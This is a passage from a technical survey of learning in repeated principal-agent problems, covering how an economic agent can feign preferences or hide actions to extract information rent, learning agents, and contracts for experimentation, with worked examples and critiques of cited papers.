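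Learning becomes harder when no percentage can induce the agent to take certain actions. In the example, action 3 costs more than action 1 and brings in less, so the agent never takes it. By watching him refuse it, the principal can learn that it costs him at least 0.8, but not whether it costs 0.9 or 1.6, because he would refuse it at every percentage in either case. The difference does her no harm today, but it may matter next week, because the same hidden weights determine the costs of next week's actions.

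Feng and colleagues call this problem "contextual action degeneracy" and use it to construct a worst case. An adversary picks the options each round so that, for most of the weights that are still possible, the agent prefers a known, profitable action to the one the principal wants to learn about. Each exploratory offer then rules out only a small fraction of those weights. With just three actions and two features, every algorithm has regret of at least order T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 32 after a million rounds and 1,000 after a trillion, when log log T is still only 3.3. With four actions and a larger number of features d, the exponent is ½ − 1/(2d), which approaches ½ as d grows.

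The true cost may be higher still. The regret of Feng and colleagues' algorithm is at most of order T^(1 − 1/(2d+1)), again leaving out a factor that depends only on d. After a million rounds, this bound is about 63,000 with two features and about 520,000 with ten, so with ten features it gives little assurance that the principal learns anything useful in that time. They prove that their algorithm is close to the best possible against a stricter benchmark, which credits the principal with the most she could earn under any weights that fit the choices so far. It is an open question whether another algorithm could do much better when the benchmark is a principal who knows the true weights.

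These are worst-case results, and ordinary markets need not present the options in such an unhelpful order. The difficulty also depends on restricting the principal to a single percentage, as when a landlord must give his tenant the same share of every crop. Feng and colleagues note that if the principal can set a separate payment for each action, as a clinic does when it pays a different sum for each level of adherence, the problem becomes almost the same as pricing several products at once, and her regret again grows only like log log T.

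## The view that a patient agent keeps a rent in every round

The binary search of Scheid and colleagues costs the principal almost nothing because the agent answers every offer honestly. An agent who expects to deal with her for years has a reason to answer dishonestly. So did the low-cost supplier facing the ratchet effect, but he could imitate only one other type. An agent with several actions can pretend to have many different preferences, some of which earn him much more than others.

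### Choosing which preferences to feign

Suppose the agent makes up a set of rewards s̃ and always takes the action that would be best for him if s̃ were true. The principal then learns s̃ instead of s. Let M̃ be the largest of the s̃_a. She believes that she must pay M̃ − s̃_a to get action a, so she picks the action j with the largest θ_a − (M̃ − s̃_a) and pays M̃ − s̃_j for it. His true payoff is

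s_j + M̃ − s̃_j,

and his problem is to find the s̃ that makes this as large as possible. The table below uses the three-action example, where s = (0, 4, 3) and θ = (1, 8, 2).

| He acts as if his rewards were | She expects to keep, from actions 1, 2 and 3 | What she does | He earns | Extra rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 3), the truth | −3, 8, 1 | Pays nothing, gets action 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 4, 9.5) | −8.5, 2.5, 2 | Pays 5.5 for action 2 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
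| (0, −6.9, −10) | 1, 1.1, −8 | Pays 6.9 for action 2 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| (0, −7.5, −10) | 1, 0.5, −8 | Pays nothing, gets action 1 | 0 | −4 |

In the second row, which is Dogan and colleagues' example, the agent pretends to love action 3, and the principal pays him 5.5 to take action 2, which he already likes best. In the third row he pretends to love action 1 instead. This works better because action 1 is worth less to her than action 3, so she will pay more to avoid it. In the last row he asks for too much, so she gives up on action 2, and he has to take action 1 for nothing to keep up the pretence.

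Dogan and colleagues state the agent's problem slightly differently, and their version contains a slip. As printed, it sets the payment for every action except the chosen one to zero when it compares what the principal would keep, although she would have to pay for most of the others too. This condition rules out the solution to their own second example, in which s = (0, 4, 3, 6), θ = (1, 8, 7, 2), and the principal pays 2.1 for action 2 and keeps 5.9. It does so because action 3 would leave her 7 if it were free, but she would have to pay at least 3 for it, which leaves her 4 at most. Setting the payment for each action to what it would take to induce it, as above, fixes the slip. It also changes the answer in the three-action example, where the printed version would limit the extra rent to 6.

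### The most he can gain

Whatever preferences the agent pretends to have, one action k appears to be his favourite, and the principal can get him to take it without paying him. She can therefore always earn at least θ_k, which is at least min θ, the smallest of her mean rewards. Since together they can earn at most W, he can earn at most W − min θ.

He can get as close to this limit as he likes. He pretends that his favourite is the action she values least, and that the action with the largest joint reward is just cheap enough for her to want to buy it. He makes every other action look too expensive. Without the feint he would earn M, so his extra rent approaches

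W − M − min θ.

In the three-action example this is 12 − 4 − 1 = 7. In the four-action example it is 12 − 6 − 1 = 5, although the feint that Dogan and colleagues chose there gains only 1.8.

If the principal's worst action harmed her, min θ would be negative and the formula would give the agent more than W. That is possible only if she cannot leave, because a principal who could get zero by ending the relationship would never accept less.

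Scheid and colleagues give the same limit of W − min θ and conclude that the principal can learn only the preferences such an agent displays. This is true if the principal assumes that every choice reflects the agent's true preferences, but some learning rules are designed to make it unprofitable for an impatient agent to feign other preferences.

No surplus is lost when the feint works, because the principal still buys action 2. Her regret of nearly 7 a round is all rent, and the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The small regret bounds for honest agents do not limit this loss, since they now describe only how quickly she learns s̃, and with a faster algorithm she starts overpaying sooner.

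The result resembles an older one about Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower can always compute optimal or near-optimal payoffs to feign. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) restate that paper's main theorem in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, writing that by feigning suitable payoffs, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin value, the most she could guarantee herself against someone trying to hurt her. In the incentive game, an agent trying to hurt the principal would always take the action worst for her, so her maximin value is min θ.

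### What the pretence costs him

The feint lowers the agent's payoff in a round only when it makes him choose an action that is not his best. This no longer happens once the principal offers 6.9 for action 2, because action 2 is then his best choice under both s̃ and s. Under s it gives him 4 + 6.9 = 10.9, far more than any other action would.

In an exploratory round of the algorithm in Dogan and colleagues, on the other hand, the principal draws her offers at random, and the feint may cost him something. Suppose he takes action i because s̃_i + π_i is at least s̃_a + π_a, although a is truly better. Then his loss is

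(s_a + π_a) − (s_i + π_i) ≤ (s_a − s̃_a) − (s_i − s̃_i).

For the pretence (0, −6.9, −10), the differences s_a − s̃_a are 0, 10.9 and 13, so the agent can lose at most 13 in one round, which he recovers in two ordinary rounds. With m = 100, the principal explores in about 1,020 of the first million rounds, so he loses at most about 13,000 by pretending, while the extra payments come to nearly 7 million. Pretending is even more worthwhile in a longer game, because the number of exploratory rounds grows only like log T. He needs some patience, since the first 100 rounds are all exploratory.

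The calculation assumes that the principal soon learns her own rewards. In the third row of the table, she keeps 1.1 from action 2 and would keep 1 from action 1. If her rewards vary a lot from round to round, she may take a very long time to notice this difference of 0.1, and the agent earns almost nothing whenever she tries to induce action 1.

The five-action example of Scheid and colleagues shows the trade-off between the agent's extra rent and the number of trials the principal needs. The formula gives a maximum extra rent of 1.61 − 0.99 − 0.07 = 0.55 a round. To get near it, the agent pretends to value action 4 highly and lets her keep, say, 0.08 from action 3 when she could have 0.07 from action 4. If he lets her keep 0.27 instead, his extra rent falls to 0.35, but the gap between the two actions is twenty times as large. The number of trials needed to tell two actions apart rises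 with the inverse square of the gap, so she needs only about 1/400 as many. The search has little effect on his total rent because it lasts 100 rounds in a game of a million, and he can lose at most about 1.4 in each.

The principal's prior knowledge can also limit how far the agent can misrepresent his rewards. In the model of Dogan and colleagues, she knows from the start a range that contains all his rewards. If she knew that his three rewards lay between 0 and 5, he could not feign a gap of more than 5, so his extra rent would be at most 5 instead of 7. The model also caps what she can pay, but the cap can be loose. In the statin simulation, she can pay up to 78, although the patients' rewards lie between −35 and 22.

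Dogan and colleagues suggest that a principal might avoid the extra rent if she knew the agent's reward values but not which action each belongs to. She would also need to use that knowledge in designing her offers, which they leave for future work. Suppose she knows that the values are 0, 3 and 4 in some order, but her offers don't use this. The agent can act as if the values were (4, 0, 3), and she will pay him 4 for action 2. He then earns 8, still twice what he would earn by acting honestly.

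### A principal who learns from every round

The agent loses little by feinting in these models because the principal cannot tell an overpaid agent from one who is barely willing to accept. Both take the action, so she learns nothing from the rounds in which she overpays. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, instead study a game in which the agent's response is a number, so each round gives the principal new evidence.

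An agent contributes x and a principal contributes y towards a target ζ that only the agent knows. In one version of the game, his cost is (ζ − x − y)² + x² and hers is (ζ − x − y)² + 2y² + 1.5x². Both want the contributions to add up to the target, but each would like the other to contribute more. She announces that she will contribute (z − x)/3, where z is her current estimate of ζ. If her estimate is correct, his best response gives her the lowest cost she could achieve by choosing both contributions herself.

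He would prefer her to believe that the target is 3ζ. She would then contribute ζ, he could contribute nothing, and his cost would be zero. She sees his contribution with some random error and uses it to update her estimate of the target. To raise her estimate, he has to contribute more now than he would like, so that she contributes more later.

Güçlü and colleagues limit him with a manipulation budget, C_T. Up to a constant factor, this is the most that his squared deviations from his short-run best response can add up to, on average, over T rounds. They prove that the worst-case regret of the best learning rule is of order

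max{log T, min{C_T, T}}.

If we ignore constants, a principal facing an honest agent loses a total of about 14 over a million rounds. If the budget is √T, where T is the number of rounds, she loses about 1,000. She loses a fixed amount in every round only if the budget grows in proportion to T.

The proof that she can't do better also relies on imitation. If she could learn every possible target accurately, an agent could behave as if his target were slightly closer to the estimate he wants her to hold, and she would reliably settle on the wrong figure. The more accurately she learns, the more the agent gains from this. The proof holds even if the agent isn't perfectly rational. He may fall short of his best possible result by an amount of order √(T · min{C_T, T}), which with a large budget is a constant amount per round.

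The principal can achieve this rate with a simple rule, even if she does not know the agent's budget. She corrects his past contributions for the effect of her own estimates, averages them, and keeps the result within the known range of targets.

In this game the agent has to keep deviating to sustain a lie. If he stops, his contributions start to reveal the true target again, and the average slowly moves back. In the game with separate actions, he can secure an extra rent for the whole relationship with a number of dishonest rounds that grows only like log T. The agent's power to mislead therefore depends on how much the principal can still learn once she has settled on a payment.

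Güçlü and colleagues also find a case in which manipulation helps the principal. They give her a crude rule that uses only the latest observation, and without manipulation her estimate of the target averages 0.46ζ. The agent wants her to believe the target is 3ζ, so he pushes her estimate up, which at first moves it closer to the truth. With a manipulation budget of 0.0003 a round, her average estimate rises to 0.476ζ and her regret falls. With a budget of 0.01, her regret is higher than without manipulation.

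This is a weak defence of manipulation. Their formula implies that manipulation lowers the principal's regret by at most about 0.3 per cent, from roughly 0.146 a round. Almost all of that regret would disappear if she used the averaging rule with an honest agent. When they raise the weight on the agent's contribution in her cost from 1.5 to 2, manipulation hurts her from the start.

### Hiding what he can do

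An agent can also mislead the principal about which actions he has. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, give the example of a software developer who hides a faster way of working while a client is planning a project. In their model, the principal cannot observe the agent's actions, so she pays for results. The agent first chooses a set of actions to disclose. The principal takes this set to be complete and offers the contract that is best for her, and the agent then does what she expects. Deng and Li treat this as the end point of a long relationship in which the agent has consistently behaved as though he had no other actions.

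The outcome depends on whether the principal can check the agent's costs. If she can't, he discloses only two options, doing nothing and the action with the largest surplus, and claims that the action costs as much as it brings in. She then has to pay him its whole value to get it, so she gains nothing. Because he bears only the true cost, he keeps the entire surplus, provided that she chooses to deal when she is indifferent. This agrees with the formula W − min θ, since doing nothing is worth zero to her.

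If the principal can check the agent's costs, the agent must actually incur every cost he discloses. He can still hide cheaper methods or waste effort. Deng and Li prove that the agent can always secure at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the largest possible surplus.

Suppose a project is worth 1 if it succeeds, and the agent can give it any probability of success y at a cost of 0.4y. If the principal knew this, she would offer him 40 per cent of the proceeds, he would make success certain, and she would keep the whole surplus of 0.6. When he discloses strategically, he makes each further increase in the chance of success appear to cost more than the last, so that offering him a smaller share would not raise her profit, and she gives him 78 per cent. He spends 0.56 on a project that he could have completed for 0.40, which wastes 0.16 of the surplus and leaves each of them with about 0.22.

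The principal can do much worse than this. Her share of the largest possible surplus can be arbitrarily close to zero, but it can be very small only if the agent's actions differ greatly in what they bring in. If the most productive action brings in L times as much as the least productive one (excluding doing nothing), she keeps at least 0.23/(1 + ln L) of that surplus when she pays a fixed percentage. For L = 100, this guarantees her only about 4 per cent.

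Under these contracts, concealment never makes the principal better off than she would be if she knew all the agent's actions. It can raise or lower total surplus, because a fully informed principal sometimes accepts less output to pay a smaller share. The model omits the agent's cost of creating the false impression and assumes that the principal never suspects him.

### Does the agent know enough?

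Dogan and colleagues doubt that feigning is a serious problem in practice. To gain the maximum, an agent would need to know all the principal's mean rewards and how she sets her offers. They argue that most agents know much less, and so are unlikely to get more than the minimum rent.

The last row of the table supports them. An agent who overestimates the principal's willingness to pay by only 0.5 ends up 4 worse off in each round than if he had been honest. But he can aim for less than the maximum. To gain 3 a round in the same example, he only has to know that action 2 is worth over 3 more to her than action 1, and that she will pay whatever his choices suggest is necessary. He can then act as if he preferred action 1 to action 2 by 3, and make action 3 look too expensive to be worth buying.

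Their statin example shows how little the agent can need to know. Using figures from a large study of patients, they put weekly healthcare costs at about $215 for a patient who hardly takes the drug and $196 for one who takes it regularly. The average patient would take it regularly for $1.69 a week. If he behaved as though he would rather not take it at all, the provider would be willing to pay him almost $19 a week. Over 40 years, the difference between the two payments comes to about $36,000. He needs only a rough idea of what his good health saves the provider, and such estimates are public.

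The pretence would also be plausible. He would behave like a patient who thinks the drug does him considerable harm, and about 6 per cent of the simulated population really do value it that little. However, the provider's uncertainty about how much regular use saves her would limit what he could gain. Her weekly costs vary so much that, even after 100 weeks at each of the two levels, her estimate of the saving would have a standard error of about $18. She might well decide that regular use was not worth $18 a week, so he would have to ask for less. A provider who relied on the published figures would be easier to exploit.

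Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, study a follower who must learn while he plays. They argue that if he sees only his own rewards, he cannot manipulate the leader and should respond as well as he can in each round. If he also sees noisy signals of her rewards, he can learn the best manipulation, which earns him more than honest responses in their simulations. Here is their example, with the leader's payoff first.

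| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a₁ | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader plays a₂ | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower always plays b₁. The leader learns that a₁ brings her 0.3 and a₂ only 0.2, so she settles on a₁ and he earns 0.1. If he answers a₁ with b₂, a₁ brings her only 0.1, so she moves to a₂ and he earns 1. This pretence lowers his payoff by 0.05 each time she tries a₁.

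The example also casts doubt on the claim about a follower who sees only his own rewards. He can tell from them that he would like the leader to play a₂. He can answer a₁ with b₂ for a while, giving up 0.05 a round, and watch whether she plays a₂ more often. He can learn what he needs to know about her rewards from her choices.

Chen and colleagues formalize this idea with a follower who starts with no information about the leader's payoffs. He reports false payoffs, sees how she responds, and tries again. For instance, if he reports that one action is best for him whatever she does, her response shows which of her own actions she prefers against it. They prove that the number of reports he needs to find the best payoffs to feign grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

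An agent in the incentive game could learn similarly, by binary search. He would pretend to increasingly dislike the action the principal wants until she stopped paying for it, and then narrow down the most she would pay.

But the theorem holds only if the leader responds to each report as if it came from someone new. Chen and colleagues are thinking of online platforms, where one person can open many accounts. A clinic patient, however, has only one history. If he feigned a gap of 8 this month and 6 the next, no single set of rewards would fit his choices, and the estimator of Dogan and colleagues would have no solution. So he has to choose his pretence at the start, when he knows least about what she would pay.

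## The view that an agent's ignorance limits his rent

In their paper on learning agents, Dogan and colleagues write that agents who know less "can only get smaller amounts of information rent". They give no proof, but the idea is plausible. A patient who has just started on a drug, for example, may not know what the clinic would pay him to take it regularly, or even how much he will mind taking it. An agent who does not know the principal's rewards cannot tell how far to misrepresent his own, and one who does not know his own makes mistakes that cost him money. But his mistakes also make his choices less informative, so the principal may pay him more to be sure of getting the action she wants.

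### Learning from mistaken choices

The estimator for informed agents searches for rewards that satisfy every inequality implied by the agent's choices, so a single mistake can leave it without a solution. For example, suppose irregular use is worth 3 more to a patient than regular use. He declines offers of 2 and 2.5 for regular use and accepts 3.5 and 4. After a bad week, he overestimates the side effects and declines 5. If none of these choices were mistakes, the gap would have to be both at most 3.5 and at least 5, which is impossible.

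Dogan and colleagues therefore allow each inequality to fail by some amount. For each round τ they add a slack y_τ, and they choose the rewards that make the sum of the slacks as small as possible. If the agent took action i in round τ, the condition is

s_i + π_i + y_τ ≥ s_a + π_a for every action a.

The slack is what the agent gave up in that round if the estimated rewards are right. In the example, a gap of 3 requires a slack of 2 to explain the refusal of 5, and no slack in any other round. Any gap between 3.5 and 4 requires only 1.5 in total, so the estimate falls in that range, which is too high. If the patient then accepts an offer of 3.2, the best-fitting range drops to between 3.2 and 3.5. Further correct choices can bring it closer to 3, as long as mistakes become rare enough.

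Dogan and colleagues assume that the agent learns his own preferences over time. After an initial period, his chance of making a wrong choice in round t is at most k√(log 2t)/√t, where k is at least 1 and is larger for agents who learn slowly. With k = 1, this bound is 23 per cent in round 100, 3 per cent in round 10,000 and 0.4 per cent in round 1,000,000. The initial period ends when the bound first drops below 1, which happens in round 2 for k = 1 and around round 730 for k = 10. The guarantees for the principal's estimate start when this period ends, so she can learn the agent's preferences only after he has largely learned them himself.

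To show that the assumption is reasonable, Dogan and colleagues prove that a simple learning rule satisfies it. The agent takes a random action with a probability that falls like 1/√t, and otherwise takes the action for which his average reward so far plus the payment is highest. But Liu and Ratliff (2025) point out in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* that the proof requires both players to use particular algorithms with particular parameters. The agent usually takes the intended action because the principal's safety margin is larger than the errors in his averages. If she paid a smaller margin, he might choose wrongly more often than the assumption allows.

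### Where the exponent 11/12 comes from

The principal explores in round t with probability m/t^(1/2 − w), where she chooses w between 0 and ¼. Ignoring constants and logarithms, she therefore explores in about t^(1/2 + w) of the first t rounds.

Suppose her estimate is off by β. A random offer exposes the error with a probability of order β², and the slack this adds is of order β. A wrong estimate therefore collects slack of order β³ per exploratory round. The true rewards also collect slack, because the agent makes about √t mistakes in t rounds. The truth fits the record better than the wrong estimate only if

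t^(1/2 + w) β³ > t^(1/2), or equivalently β > t^(−w/3).

The principal cannot rule out errors smaller than order t^(−w/3), so her margin has to be of that order. Over T rounds the margins add up to order T^(1 − w/3), while exploration costs her order T^(1/2 + w). As w approaches ¼, the margins approach order T^(11/12) and the exploration cost approaches order T^(3/4), so the margins are the larger term.

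More exploration would help the principal. At w = 3/8, both terms would be of order T^(7/8). But the limit on w keeps the agent's learning rule within the assumed error rate. He has tried each action about √t times, so his averages are off by about t^(−1/4), and the probability that a random offer makes two actions differ in value to him by less than this error is of the same order. If she made random offers more often, he would face too many choices between nearly equal actions to stay within the assumed error rate.

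One step in the proof fails, but the bound keeps the same order. Dogan and colleagues claim that the principal's chance of aiming for the wrong action falls roughly like 1/√t, whatever the rewards are. This cannot hold when two actions are almost equally good for the pair, because noisy data cannot separate them by any fixed round. However, if all the principal's estimates are within β_t of the truth, the action she picks is at most 4β_t worse than the best one, so these mistakes only add another term of order T^(1 − w/3) to the bound. The problem with the bound in their first paper doesn't recur, because here she explores often enough to justify the shrinking margin.

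If regret is of order T^(11/12), the average loss per round falls like T^(−1/12), so the principal needs 4,096 (2¹²) times as many rounds to halve it. With regret of order √T, she would need only four times as many.

### Five years of battery contracts

Dogan and colleagues simulated the battery-storage contracts described earlier. In each one-hour round, the aggregator, the company that pools the batteries, decides how much capacity to reserve for the utility. With a thousand electric cars drawing 2 kilowatts each, for example, it could offer up to 2 megawatts. Dogan and colleagues divided the capacity into five or ten ranges, ran contracts of 1,000 to 40,000 hours (up to about four and a half years), and repeated each setting five times.

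In longer contracts, the utility's final estimates were more accurate and its payments were closer to those of a fully informed utility. The payments were further off with ten actions than with five. Cumulative regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, which Dogan and colleagues say matches their theory.

That is weak support for the theory, because the bound predicts almost no improvement over this range. They set w = 1/5, so the leading term is of order T^(14/15)√(log 2T), and its average per round falls by only about 5 per cent between 1,000 and 40,000 rounds. Much of the improvement may reflect less exploration, because the utility explores with a probability of 63 per cent in round 1,000 and 21 per cent in round 40,000.

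The theoretical margin is also far too large to use. Its formula contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of actions, and in this example it gives a margin of trillions of dollars, although the utility can pay at most $60. The simulation must have used a much smaller margin.

The simulated aggregator makes mistakes, but it never exaggerates its costs on purpose. It chooses at random in about 3,900 of the 40,000 rounds and otherwise picks the option with the best average. A real aggregator is a company that deals with the same utility for years and has a strong incentive to estimate how much its capacity saves the utility, so it is a poor example of an agent too unsophisticated to exaggerate its costs.

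### An agent who acts on his own averages

Dogan and colleagues assume that the agent takes the action that is truly best for him in most rounds, even though he is supposed to be learning. Liu and Ratliff instead assume that he takes the action for which his average reward so far plus the payment is highest. His initial guesses and his rewards can be anything between 0 and 1.

Such an agent can stay ignorant forever. In an example from Liu and Ratliff, action 1 gives him a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and action 2 gives the same reward with probability 0.9. He starts by believing that both are worth nothing. The principal pays him to try action 1, and he happens to get the reward. His average for action 1 then stays above zero, so he keeps choosing it and never tries action 2 unless the principal pays him enough. He earns 0.1 a round on average instead of 0.9, so his rent over M is −0.8.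 If the principal also wants action 1, she gets it for nothing, whereas an informed agent would demand 0.8.

Here the agent's ignorance does more than limit his rent. But he would not stay this ignorant under Liu and Ratliff's algorithm, because the principal pays him to try every action many times. They measure regret against a principal who knows what the agent believes in each round, and therefore the smallest payment the agent would accept.

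That payment keeps changing, so the binary search of Scheid and colleagues does not work. Suppose the agent has tried his favourite action nine times, with an average reward of 0.6, and the principal is searching for the payment that would make him switch to another action. He refuses an offer, takes his favourite again and gets a reward of 1. His average rises to 0.64, so the payment needed to make him switch rises by 0.04. If the principal had already narrowed her search to a range smaller than 0.04, that payment may now lie outside it.

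Liu and Ratliff add a check to the search. After each refusal, the principal immediately repeats the last offer that he accepted. If he now refuses that too, she knows that the payment has moved above her range, so she stops and adds an allowance. The search takes at most 2 log₂ T rounds, with the logarithm rounded up, and the result exceeds the payment he needs by at most

4/T + (log₂ T)/N_a + 2/N_min,

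where N_a is the number of times he has tried the action she is asking about and N_min is the number for the action he has tried least. With a million rounds and 10,000 tries of every action, the error is at most 0.0022. If he has tried one action only ten times, it can exceed 0.2, even if that action is useless to the principal. It may be his favourite, and then its average determines what she has to pay for all the others.

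The algorithm works in phases. In each phase, the principal buys each promising action about four times as often as in the previous phase.

1. She buys each action that she has already discarded a moderate number of times, offering slightly more than 1 so that he always accepts.
2. She searches for the payment he needs for each remaining action.
3. She adds an allowance for later changes in his averages and buys each remaining action many times.
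4. She tests each remaining action against the others and discards those that fail.

The test in the last step lets the principal compare joint rewards although she never sees the agent's rewards. For each remaining action, she offers a payment of 1 plus her own average reward, and she adds a small bonus to the action she is testing. Once both players have good estimates, the agent's total from each action, before the bonus, is about 1 plus the action's joint reward. In the five-action example of Scheid and colleagues, these totals are about 1.94, 2.23, 2.61, 1.68 and 2.24. If she tests action 4, he takes action 3 unless the bonus exceeds 0.93, so she can discard action 4.

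Liu and Ratliff prove that the principal's regret is at most of order √(KT log(KT)) for large T, where K is the number of actions. Apart from the logarithm, no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even with an informed agent. However, when the agent is informed and one action is clearly best, the regret of IPA grows only like log T. Liu and Ratliff's algorithm cannot achieve that, because it keeps buying the discarded actions, and they leave open whether another algorithm could.

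They also allow the agent to ignore his averages and explore, with a probability that falls like √(log 2t)/√t. The principal must know an upper bound on this probability. She repeats each search often enough that he almost certainly answers at least one repetition without exploring. She then tries the resulting payments from lowest to highest, abandoning any he refuses more often than exploration could explain. She also repeats each elimination test and uses the majority result. The allowance must now be of order T^(−1/3), and her regret is at most of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

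Liu and Ratliff use the same methods to study the agent Dogan and colleagues assume, who takes his truly best action whenever he isn't exploring. They reduce the regret bound from T^(11/12) to order √(KT), again ignoring logarithmic factors, even when they count uncollected incentives as a cost to the principal. The exponent of 11/12 therefore came from the estimation method, not from the agent's ignorance.

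| How the agent chooses | Principal's algorithm | Order of her regret bound | Extra rounds needed to halve its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always truly best | IPA, Scheid and colleagues | √T | 4 times as many |
| Truly best, with occasional mistakes | Dogan and colleagues | T^(11/12) | 4,096 times as many |
| Truly best, with occasional mistakes | Liu and Ratliff | √T | 4 times as many |
| Best by his own averages | Liu and Ratliff | √T | 4 times as many |
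| Best by his own averages, with exploration | Liu and Ratliff | T^(2/3) | 8 times as many |

When d features describe each action and the agent acts on his own estimates without exploring, the regret bound is of order d^(4/3)T^(2/3). The principal again narrows down the weights the agent might place on the features, as in the method of Scheid and colleagues. But his estimates of these weights change as he learns, so an answer he gives today could lead her to rule out the true weights. She therefore has to rule out weights more cautiously, and Liu and Ratliff do not know whether the extra regret is avoidable.

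All these results rely on the agent's behavior changing less and less over time. A learning agent resembles a series of slightly different agents, each closer to the one before it. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025) studies agents who differ and can arrive in any order. If the principal does not know in advance how they respond to incentives, any algorithm can have regret proportional to T. If she knows how each possible agent responds but not which one has arrived, regret of order √T is possible again.

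### Who collects the margin

The regret identity separates what the principal loses through the agent's mistakes from what she pays him in rent. In the three-action example, suppose she offers 0.5 for action 2, his true favourite. If he takes it, he earns 4.5, a rent of 0.5 over M. If he mistakenly takes action 3, he earns 3, which is 1 less than M, and the pair lose 7 of surplus.

| Share of rounds with this mistake | Surplus lost per round | His rent over M per round | Her regret per round |
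|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One in ten | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| One in three | 2.33 | 0 | 2.33 |

If the margin stays the same, then, mistakes reduce his rent, as Dogan and colleagues suggest. They also increase the principal's regret.

But the margin changes over time. In the regret bound of Dogan and colleagues, the largest term comes mainly from the margins, which go to the agent, while the term for his mistakes is only of order √(T log T). Even if the constant in the margin were 1 and the logarithm were dropped, the principal would still pay a margin of 0.63 in the millionth round.

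The allowance in Liu and Ratliff's algorithm is smaller, but the total is still large. In the first phase, the principal pays slightly more than 1 for every action. The allowance is about ¼ in the second phase and halves in each phase after that. In the five-action example with a million rounds, the algorithm's constants give the agent a total rent over M of roughly 60,000 or more. An informed agent earns less than 7 from IPA in the same example. No theorem shows that the principal must pay a learning agent this much, and a better algorithm might pay him far less. Still, these payments contradict the general claim that an agent who knows less earns less.

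The same algorithm would pay an informed agent the same allowance, and he would make no mistakes. The principal's belief that the agent may still be learning raises his rent, while actual ignorance only lowers his payoff. He therefore does best when he knows his own preferences but the principal thinks he doesn't.

### Can a learning agent feign?

Dogan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn his true rewards and then act as if they were different. Even before he has finished learning, his ignorance of them does little to protect the principal. Suppose he knows her rewards, s, but may be wrong by up to ε about each of his own, θ. By feigning different rewards, he can get nearly s_j + θ_j − min θ if she buys action j, so he wants her to buy the action with the largest joint reward. At worst, he picks an action whose joint reward is 2ε below the largest. In the three-action example,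 the best joint reward is 12 and the next is 5, so he picks correctly unless he is wrong by at least 3.5 about one of his rewards.

The agent loses much more from mistakes about the principal's rewards than from mistakes about his own. In one case, overestimating her willingness to pay by 0.5 reduced his payoff by 4 a round. The claim that ignorance limits his rent is therefore convincing when he does not know her rewards, at least until he works them out from her offers. It is much weaker when he does not know his own, which he also learns with experience.

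Dogan and colleagues also describe their solution as the worst case for a more sophisticated agent. Their regret bound cannot support this claim, because it assumes that the agent acts on his honest estimates.

Research tends to treat learning and manipulation separately. In its review of related work, *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) cites one group of papers on principals who must learn unknown rewards, and it cites Wu and colleagues, who study an agent who manipulates what the principal learns. That agent misreports his type but does not have to discover his own rewards.

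An agent who did both would benefit from the new estimator's slack. The original estimator forced him to choose one pretence at the start, but the new one always produces an estimate. If a patient asks for too much and the clinic stops paying for regular use, he can start accepting lower offers when the clinic next explores, and the clinic will gradually treat his earlier refusals as mistakes.

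## The view that learning creates a rent of its own

In the models so far, the principal could see which action the agent took, but a drug company that hires a researcher to test an idea may see only whether he has succeeded. Neither side knows at first whether the idea is good. Each failure makes success look less likely, but only if the researcher tried, and only he knows whether he did. Economists who study contracts for experimentation have shown that this private knowledge can earn him a rent even if he knew no more than the company when he signed.

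### What a secret shirker knows

Suppose the idea is good with probability 0.5. In each round, the researcher succeeds with probability 0.4 if the idea is good and he works, and he cannot succeed otherwise. Working costs him c per round, and the project ends at the first success or after two rounds. The principal can reward success, but she cannot see his effort or make him pay her anything.

If he works and fails in the first round, the probability that the idea is good drops to

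(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375.

His chance of success in the second round is then 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15, so a bonus of c/0.15 just covers his cost. If c is 3, as in the rest of this example, the bonus is 20.

Now suppose he secretly did nothing in the first round. The principal sees no success, lowers her estimate to 0.375 and offers the same 20. But he has learned nothing, so he still puts the probability at 0.5 and his chance of success at 0.2. He expects to collect 4 for work that costs him 3, so his gain from having shirked is 1, or c/3 in general.

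To make him work in the first round, she has to leave him at least that much. The smallest bonus b that does this satisfies 0.2b − 3 = 1, so b is again 20. If the project lasted only one round, a bonus of 15 would be enough. His rent is 1, measured against the zero he would get by refusing the job.

The agent earns this rent without ever using private information. He works in both rounds, so he and the principal always agree on how likely the idea is to be good. She pays him for what he could have known if he had shirked. If both knew from the start that the idea was good, they would learn nothing from a failure, a bonus of 7.5 would cover his cost in either round, and he would earn no rent.

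The rent can also shorten the project. Suppose a success is worth 25 to the principal. With one round, she pays a bonus of 15 for a success and earns 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. With two rounds, the agent succeeds with probability 0.32, but the bonus is 20, so she earns only 0.32 × 5 = 1.6 on average. She therefore prefers to stop after one failure, even though a second attempt would cost 3 and bring in 3.75 on average.

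That plan is hard for her to keep. Once he has failed, she can earn another 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 by paying for a second attempt. A researcher who expects her to do this will not work for 15 in the first round.

### Investors who cannot promise to stop

Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, study an investor who has this problem. An entrepreneur with no money of his own asks her to fund a project one period at a time. She can refuse in any period but cannot commit to refusing in a later one. He can spend the money on the project or pocket it.

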